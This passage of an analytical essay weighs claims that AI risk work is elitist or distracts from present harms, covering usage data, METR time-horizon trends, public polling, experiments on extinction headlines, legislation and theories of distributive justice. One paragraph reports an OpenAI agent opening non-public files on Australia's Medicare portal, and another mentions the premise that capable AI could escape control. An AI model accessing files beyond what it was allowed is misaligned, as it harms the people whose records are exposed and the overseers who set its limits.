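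Limiting the model to selected users is sensible if its abilities are as dangerous as the companies think, but it divides defenders into two classes. A bank on the list can search its own software for weaknesses, while a small clinic off the list has to wait for someone else to find them. The clinic might still be safer than if everyone had the model, depending on how quickly the selected users share their repairs, whether they repair the software that small organisations run, and who draws up the list. At present, the company selling the product draws it up.

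### Who gains from it

People who use AI more do not necessarily benefit more from it. Axios reports that higher-skilled workers were gaining more from Claude than entry-level workers, perhaps because the higher-skilled workers could fill the gaps in its knowledge. People in poorer countries used it more to automate tasks, while people in richer countries used it more to assist workers. The researchers thought it was too early to say what this would mean for jobs.

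However, there is a case that people who can't afford professional help gain more from AI than people who can. About three-quarters of the ChatGPT conversations in the OpenAI study were about everyday matters such as practical guidance, information and writing. A free explanation of an eviction notice may help a tenant who can't afford a lawyer a lot, provided it is correct, but it adds little for someone with a lawyer in the family. Usage data can't settle this because it doesn't show outcomes, such as whether the tenant kept her home.

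According to Mediasat, Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in its latest quarter, and OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter. Much of this revenue pays for computing, and neither figure is profit. Saving time with AI does not give customers a stake in the companies, so if the largest gains from AI eventually come as returns on capital, most users will not share in them.

### Whom its failures reach

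In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Medicare covers rich and poor Australians, including people who have never used a chatbot. The incident supports a premise of the access reply, that people can be exposed to an AI system because someone else runs it. It is weaker evidence of harm, since opening a file is less serious than publishing it or changing someone's record.

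The case also fits badly into the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety because it concerns both. AI ethics often deals with privacy breaches at public services, and AI safety often deals with agents that get into places closed to outsiders. Better control of agents would help with both problems.

But failures of this kind spread risk more evenly than most. Nearly every Australian depends on Medicare, whereas only defendants receive the crime-risk scores that Crawford wrote about. Whether a failure reaches everyone depends on where the system is used. Giving more agents access to banks, hospitals and government departments would expose more people to their failures, though a rich person could still recover from a mistake more easily than a poor one.

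The evidence on jobs is more contested. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They titled their update "No Widespread Displacement", so they were describing a problem for one group of young workers, not a general loss of jobs. Wu challenged the evidence in September.

Something other than AI may have caused the gap between the two groups. Technology companies, which have many of the exposed jobs, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. A gap of 19% also doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs, because employers may have stopped advertising entry-level posts, or employment in the comparison group may have grown. A good test would be to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times and check whether each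 hired fewer young people soon after adopting it.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the victims would not quite match the critics' picture. Many of the jobs exposed to AI are in programming and office work, and they often require a degree. A graduate who can't find a first job in software has suffered a real loss, but she is probably better off than the Starbucks worker whose shifts change without notice. So AI's present harms reach some fairly privileged people, which slightly weakens the claim that comfortable people can ignore them.

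### Whether AI is still improving

The trajectory reply needs a forecast, and the best-known basis for one is the time horizon devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to models. They fit a curve that can be written as:

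P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two working days.

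METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. At that rate it grows about eightfold in a year. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people in the industry often share the chart, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. Software tasks are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

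Statisticians have found problems with the exact estimates of AI time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

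The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, examined uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take people. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It remains untested whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look slower than it was.

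The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, called the Capabilities Index. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A point has no everyday meaning, and a model that scores 10% higher isn't 10% more capable.

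The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb for converting the index into time horizons, in which five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's trend. This agreement is less impressive because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

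Both measures favour tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when software can test them. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because years may pass before anyone knows whether it was good.

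In November 2026, METR tried to address this by evaluating public models on work relevant to AI research, including longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

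### The sceptical reading

Naam argues that the well-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a real workplace. Using figures Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's work, he estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and broken tools. Task lengths estimated from the Epoch index were 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one.

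This is strong evidence against treating benchmarks as descriptions of office work, but weaker evidence that progress has stalled. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Its agents therefore seem to succeed about 50% of the time on tasks of two or three hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take minutes, so sceptics and enthusiasts can each cite the figure that supports their view.

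The success rate that matters depends on the purpose. An employer may find even 80% too low for work that nobody checks. Someone trying to break into a computer can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so a much lower rate is enough to be dangerous.

Naam anticipates the objection that fast growth would soon close the gap. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or twenty months at METR's pace. He replies that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than that pace from June to October, so the gap is widening. If this continued, it would be a serious problem for the trajectory reply, but the period is short, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have delegated different tasks as the models improved. If they delegated harder ones, the success rate would understate the improvement.

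Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. An average over such different tasks can't show whether AI is close to replacing the whole job, because the tasks the agents do worst may hold up the rest. The company says that people remain central to its research.

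AI may also be speeding up AI development already. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best estimate is that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them up to 12 times as fast.

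METR also acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but computing power is only one of those inputs. Zvi, who fears extinction from AI, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its successors without needing people, less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes no obstacles. METR found no major obstacle for the next twelve months but had little confidence in that finding.

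This evidence supports a narrower premise than the one the trajectory reply uses. AI is improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers, and probably more slowly at work that needs judgement. Nobody has shown that this will lead to superintelligence. The reply also depends on a separate premise, that a more capable system would escape control, which these measures do not test. But O'Neil's doubts about the forecast are harder to defend now that AI does part of the work of AI researchers.

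### Who has a say

Insiders differ from everyone else most in what they can know and decide. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's findings, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement on a matter that METR's researchers found hard to interpret.

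OpenAI argues that the law should require laboratories to publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such a law would let outsiders know more of what the laboratories know, but it would not give them a vote on whether to continue the work.

Users have some influence as customers, but less than their number suggests. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so they have no subscription to cancel. They are still worth something to advertisers, and OpenAI reported that an advertising trial reached over $100 million in annualized revenue in less than six weeks. The company would notice if many users left, but one user among 1.2 billion can't influence what it trains next.

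Most of the access reply's factual premises therefore hold. Ordinary people do use AI, and its failures can reach people who don't. This refutes the claim that AI matters only to the rich, though few of the critics made it. The evidence for the trajectory reply is stronger on whether AI will keep improving than on where the improvement will end, so the reply weakens but doesn't refute the charge that AI risk work serves only the people who write it. Neither reply refutes the charge about authority, because a few companies decide who gets the strongest models and how much the public may learn about them, even though a billion people have a chatbot.

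## What the public fears, and whether fear of catastrophe displaces other concerns

Calling a fear elitist means claiming that comfortable people hold it and most other people do not. Pollsters can check this claim and, to some extent, whether people who hear about extinction care less about the harms AI already causes. Both results depend heavily on how the question is asked, because someone who agrees that a danger deserves attention may still rank it last among other concerns.

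### Who worries about AI

More American voters dislike AI than like it. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, and found that 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% an unfavourable one (The Washington Times, 2026). 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite. None of these answers is about extinction. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) compared AI's unpopularity with that of the Democratic Party. Few voters presumably dislike the party because they expect it to cause human extinction, so AI's unpopularity need not reflect that fear either.

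In another poll of registered voters, Fox News found that 66% were concerned about AI, up from 56% in 2023, so the concern is not confined to an elite. It rose most among women, voters without a college degree, Democrats and liberals. This doesn't show that voters without degrees worry more than graduates, because their concern may have started lower. When Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters in April 2026, 60% of women without a degree viewed AI unfavourably, about the same as Democrats (61%) and independents (64%).

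The best evidence on income comes from Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic campaigns on AI, so it had a motive to find a worried public. 60% of respondents were concerned that AI would replace human relationships, and 57% that it would cause mass unemployment. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which Seismic staff co-wrote, reports that optimism was concentrated among men and better-off people, and that people on lower incomes were much more worried about AI's effects. It suggests that wealthy people trust institutions because the system works for them, and that they see AI as part of that system. This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it.

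Seismic reports that women are "2.2 times more concerned about AI than men", but its announcement doesn't give the question or percentages behind the ratio. Other studies find gaps of very different sizes. Northeastern University (2026) describes research in the United States and Canada in which women were about 11% more likely than men to think AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a Pew study in which American women were twice as likely as men to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

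These results may be less contradictory than they look. Suppose 62% of women and 50% of men are above the midpoint of a scale of worry, and both groups' answers follow bell curves of the same width. Then about 4.5% of women will be above the level that 2.3% of men exceed. The same modest difference between the sexes produces a ratio of 1.2 at the midpoint and almost 2 among the most worried, so a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

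Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that, among AI experts, women were far more worried than men about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information. The critics' argument depends on the claim that social position affects which dangers people take seriously. This comparison is a rough test of that claim, and the result supports it.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* provides some evidence on race. It combined a representative survey of 2,774 adults with an additional sample of ethnic minority voters, and found that people mostly wanted protection from AI and that their views were broadly consistent across demographic groups. The report opens with a remark from a former teacher in Lancashire, who apparently saw AI itself as elitist: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

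Between regions, the pattern is reversed. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to feel nervous. So worry about AI may be more common in rich regions but stronger among the poorer people who live there. Asia includes Japan and Singapore, so this is only a loose comparison of rich and poor countries, though Sweden fits the pattern. Futurion (2026) found that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in Seismic's five countries, and were most pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment.

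### Who worries about extinction

Most of these polls measure unease about AI in general, and someone who fears for her job may not fear superintelligence. The most useful evidence on fear of extinction comes from polls that asked about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which says reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

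*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the statement's exact wording and finds less agreement among students at an elite university than among American voters. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. If this were an elite worry, the students would probably have agreed more often than the voters. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 Washington Post article that suggests such a pattern, describing how "elite schools like Stanford" became fixated on an AI apocalypse.

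The small Harvard sample can't explain a gap of 30 points, since its margin of error would be about six points if the students were chosen at random. But the polls took place at different times, and the students were much younger than the average voter. A fair test would compare Harvard students with people of the same age who didn't go to university. The result is still evidence against the idea that highly educated people fear extinction and ordinary people don't.

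The 70% figure probably exaggerates how much people care. Agreeing with a statement commits respondents to nothing, and they tend to agree with whatever they are shown. "A global priority" could mean one of the world's three most urgent problems or one of its hundred most important. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that an earlier survey by the same organisation found 59% agreement and 26% disagreement, which is still a clear majority.

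The results differ when surveys make people choose among concerns. In Seismic's survey, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll from a year later, by the British research firm Public First, in which AI ranked higher. Just over a third of the more than 18,000 people polled in 15 countries placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The two surveys can't establish a trend, because one asked about "the use of AI" and the other about "AI development", and a question about the next five years invites people to think ahead.

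Existential risk did come last in a separate American test that *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports, but the test did not measure what people fear. In October 2025, researchers showed 1,063 people 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs had the highest average, followed by children. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth rather than last.

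The method, maximum difference scaling, is good at finding which message works best because people can't call everything important. For the same reason, it can't show how much they care about any theme. One theme has to finish last, even if everyone dreads everything on the list. A parent might be terrified of extinction and still find a message about her child's chatbot more compelling, because she can do something about the chatbot tonight. The same paper reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, which is compatible with that theme finishing last.

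Smaller, more detailed surveys also suggest that people think first of other dangers. Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 possible concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. The study found no significant political difference, but Travis M., who wrote the longer account of it, says that only 403 people took part and that a sample that small could miss a modest difference.

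AI researchers answer in much the same way. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let them state their worries in their own words. Only 3% said they were most worried about existential risk, and it wasn't among the ten most common concerns. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% might still write about disinformation. But the result counts against both the idea that expertise in AI naturally leads to a preoccupation with extinction and the critics' claim that the technical elite as a whole has that preoccupation.

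### Why some people rejected the statement

Rethink Priorities also asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. Researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could count towards more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
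| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection resembles the critics' complaint about priority, so that complaint is not limited to academics either. But about 123 people raised it, or 11% of all participants, and the priorities they had in mind were often climate change, war and pandemics. One participant thought resources for AI should go to "climate change and social movements". Many of them would presumably also have objected to ranking algorithmic bias beside nuclear war.

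Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. This age difference may help explain the low figure at Harvard, but the researchers had not planned the comparison and wanted a larger study to confirm the result. They also warned that people may not know why they disagree and may invent a reason when asked.

Some of the reasons people gave in 2023 for doubting the danger are weaker now. One person doubted it because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, and another thought AI could do only what its programmers told it. Someone who reasoned like this might answer differently after using a current model. The objection about priorities doesn't depend on what AI can do, so better models would not necessarily change it.

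Concern about extinction therefore seems to be widespread but shallow, since many people accept that the danger deserves attention but few mention it first. This matters for the complaint about authority because, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* points out, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens when the public does not treat an issue as important. Even when most people share a fear, lobbyists and specialists can still write the policy among themselves, which is part of why people in AI safety disagree about whether to build a popular movement.

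### The distraction argument

Critics also say that fear of extinction takes something away from people whom AI is already hurting. The fullest short statement of this argument is a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema. Its four authors are three academics and a Google vice president. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study a limited number of risks, and funders have limited money.
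2. Making extinction by AI a global priority would use up some of these resources.
3. That share would come from work on surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and other documented harms, or from problems such as climate change.
4. Rules written for a hypothetical superintelligence may fit present problems badly.
5. Extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, so the exchange is a bad one.

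Their example for the fourth step is open models. A government that feared a runaway AI might restrict the release of models and training data, which would make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI systems and for small firms to compete with large ones. Friendlier relations between the two fields wouldn't remove this conflict.

The third step is the weakest. Richards and colleagues write that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention from current concerns, but the attention could come from other subjects. A legislature that spends a week on extinction might otherwise have spent it on tax, and a donor who gives to AI safety might otherwise have given to malaria research. Discussing extinction could also make people more interested in AI as a whole. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they write that talk of rogue superintelligence could usefully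 draw attention to AI safety, though they add that the tactic may backfire.

The moral argument depends mostly on the fifth step. The essay compares extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, which could destroy humanity but receives little money because it is so improbable. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten could accept everything the essay says about finite resources and still reasonably conclude that taking money from other problems is justified rather than a distraction. The authors don't want research on existential risk to stop. They object only to ranking the risk from AI with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

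In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalized the popular press's version of the distraction argument. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if discussion has those effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows logically, so the argument succeeds if both premises are true. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

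| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, as money could go to both kinds of problem |
| Executives dominate the policy debate and favour self-regulation | Partly: they are prominent, but so are academics and others | More likely their existing power and resources | It could, though companies in every industry resist regulation |
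| Companies steer the debate towards the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | To some extent, if they also play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent laws suggest not | California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk | In principle |

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, and their points about causation are good. ChatGPT could have caused both investment and fear to rise, just as hot weather increases both ice cream sales and sunburn. And ministers would listen to an executive with a billion customers whatever he talked about.

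Some of their other evidence is thin. To show that companies do not use distant risks as a distraction, they cite the allegation that OpenAI made employees sign agreements that stopped them from warning regulators. But a company can silence its staff about specific failures and still talk freely about hypothetical ones. They also mention that Google's chief executive called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable". Google was responding to a public embarrassment, so this is little evidence of what it chooses to discuss when nobody is complaining.

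The formal version is also easier to refute than it needs to be, because it claims all four effects together and so fails if any one is missing. A critic needs only one effect that takes something away from work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues allow for this, writing that the discussion could cause *some* distraction, and that cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data might be a high priority for current risks but useless against existential ones. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is a reason to check their examples, which anyone can do, but not to reject their logic.

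### Whether work on present harms would cover both

Critics further argue that nobody loses by starting with present harms if the measures that protect people now would also prevent a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues examine two versions of this argument.

The first argument is that any disaster would require human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor oversight, which society already has good reasons to correct, so special work on superintelligence is unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting these failings would reduce many risks, but reply that somebody would have to study the catastrophic scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The claim that every technological disaster results from human failings is true, but it doesn't help identify which ones to correct.

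The second version appears in the Noema essay, where Richards and colleagues argue that an AI would need people until the whole economy was automated, from mines to chip factories. They say each step towards that point would be a checkpoint where people could intervene, so society could wait for clearer signs of danger. Swoboda and colleagues answer that most of these checkpoints come after a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion, and it might persuade them not to intervene. The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build it. People could use that one only if they already took the danger seriously, which brings back the competition for attention that the argument was supposed to avoid.

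### What alarming headlines do to readers

Researchers can test one part of the distraction argument, the claim that news about extinction makes readers care less about current harms, by showing the news to some people and comparing their answers with those of others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 included 3,000 Americans, Study 2 included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 included 4,800 Americans.

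Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the result. They then asked participants whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how probable those outcomes were within ten years (likelihood), and how significant they would be if they happened (impact).

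The table gives the estimated effect of the headlines about existential risk. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would appear to be confirmed by chance even if all were false.

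| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
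| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made readers somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of the estimates for immediate harm also went up, though only one increase is statistically convincing. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, is the only result that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and did not repeat the fall. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one.

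Participants thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of both about equally. It is odd to give human extinction and biased software similar scores. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 leaves no room to distinguish something very bad from extinction. The similar scores are a reason not to treat such ratings as a measure of what people would sacrifice to prevent each outcome.

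Another weakness of the experiment is that participants could raise their score for extinction without lowering their score for anything else, whereas dividing £100 between two charities would have forced a trade-off. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults for its Pulse project, and support for "AI ethics" increased when the question no longer contrasted it with more speculative harms. Some of the apparent rivalry between the two concerns may therefore come from questions that present them as rivals.

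Hoes summed up the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to AI safety, went further, saying people should generally assume that such claims of distraction are false. It also criticized Hoes for calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. If anything, her wording makes the finding more credible, since she evidently had no wish to flatter people who fear extinction.

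The experiment measured what members of the public thought immediately after reading five headlines. Years of coverage might have effects that a few minutes of reading do not, and Richards and colleagues were also worried about regulators and researchers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms; such a gap could form even if public opinion stayed the same.

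### Searches, money and laws

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Grunewald's evidence about what institutions do, gathered in 2023 after the pause letter and the extinction statement had put existential risk from AI in the news. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations stayed level or increased during and after that period. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected other searches, controlling for interest in AI generally. An increase of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for "copyright". Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

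This is weak evidence, as Grunewald acknowledged. The estimate assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, but a news story about an AI company could easily do so. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. The public may also have paid too little attention to extinction for it to displace much. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. It also reports that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots, so a present harm did more to interest people in regulation than the warnings about extinction had.

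The evidence on funding is similar. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants to organisations that work on present harms, including Gebru's institute, DAIR. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work, with no timetable. If concern about extinction was reducing the critics' funding, the effect wasn't obvious. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may have predated the change in public debate.

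Rising budgets don't rule out displacement either. If funding for AI ethics grew by 20% in a year when it would have grown by 60% without competition from AI safety, the field would have lost money to AI safety even as its budgets rose. To detect that, researchers would need to know what funders would otherwise have done, perhaps by asking foundations which proposals they turned down and why.

The two fields' budgets are also hard to compare directly. AI companies pay for much of the safety research themselves, a tool that explains a model's decisions could count towards either field, and the totals have probably changed a great deal since 2023. Both fields are small compared with the industry. Even if the philanthropies had paid out $200 million in a single year, that would have been less than 1% of the $25.2 billion that Swoboda and colleagues cite for investment in generative AI.

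The critics' best example from government is Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. The comparison is reasonable if the existing bodies do handle those harms. It matters to someone harmed by a biased benefits system whether her government was holding equally serious meetings about that problem.

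Government action gives less support to the critics. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more distant dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, so he was not neglecting present harms in favour of future ones. But a vetoed bill still takes up months of legislators' time, so counting only the bills that become law underestimates how much attention a subject received.

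More recent laws have dealt with both catastrophic risks and other harms. In September 2025 Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed Senate Bill 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's RAISE Act deals with severe harm from the most advanced models. Congress has done much less than the states, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

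These examples refute the strong claim that a legislature worried about catastrophe will ignore everything else, but they can't show what the chatbot law would have contained if nobody had been working on the other bill. Researchers could use legislative records to investigate that, by counting the committee hours and specialist staff each subject received and tracing provisions on discrimination or workers' rights through successive drafts to see whether negotiators gave them up to save provisions on catastrophic risk.

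## Distributive justice between present harms and future catastrophe

Even an exact measure of how much attention extinction risk takes from present harms would not settle how to divide money between the two. A government might be able to help people whom careless software has made poorer, or pay for research that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, but not both. Moral philosophers have argued about such choices for decades, mostly using examples from medicine, and three of their theories imply different ways to divide the budget.

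### Three theories of what people are owed

Utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing and choose whatever gives the largest expected total. They often favour giving money to the poor, because an extra pound does more for someone who has little. But they count an extra unit of wellbeing the same whether the person's life is miserable or happy.

Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. In his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared this view to the way people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian likewise helps someone because her life is bad, whether or not her neighbour's is better. Egalitarians object to the gap between the two lives, so, as Parfit pointed out, they must see something good in a change that harms the better off and helps nobody. Extinction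 is the extreme case because it would leave no gaps, yet a prioritarian can find nothing good in it.

Contractualists ask what people could justify to one another. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, summarises T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an action is right only if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so nobody can combine many small complaints into a large one. Rüger imagines a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist compares Ann's complaint with each headache separately and always saves her, whereas a utilitarian must let her die if there are enough headaches.

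Philosophers who refuse to add up such complaints have reasons beyond the intuition about Ann. Curran (2025) explains in *Longtermism and aggregation* that nobody experiences the sum of a million headaches, so it is unclear whose complaint the total is supposed to be. Some also think that weighing a dying person's life against trivial complaints is disrespectful to her.

### A worked example

Suppose two programmes cost the same. Programme A is certain to raise each of one million badly-off people from 16 to 25 on a scale of wellbeing, perhaps by repairing the systems that wrongly refuse them loans and benefits. Programme B pays for research that lowers by *p* the chance that all 8 billion people, each at 64, fall to 0. These numbers are invented, and real lives vary more than this.

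A simple prioritarian rule is to add up the square roots of people's wellbeing, so that each extra unit counts for less the better a person's life already is. A contractualist compares the largest gain that any one person can expect from each programme.

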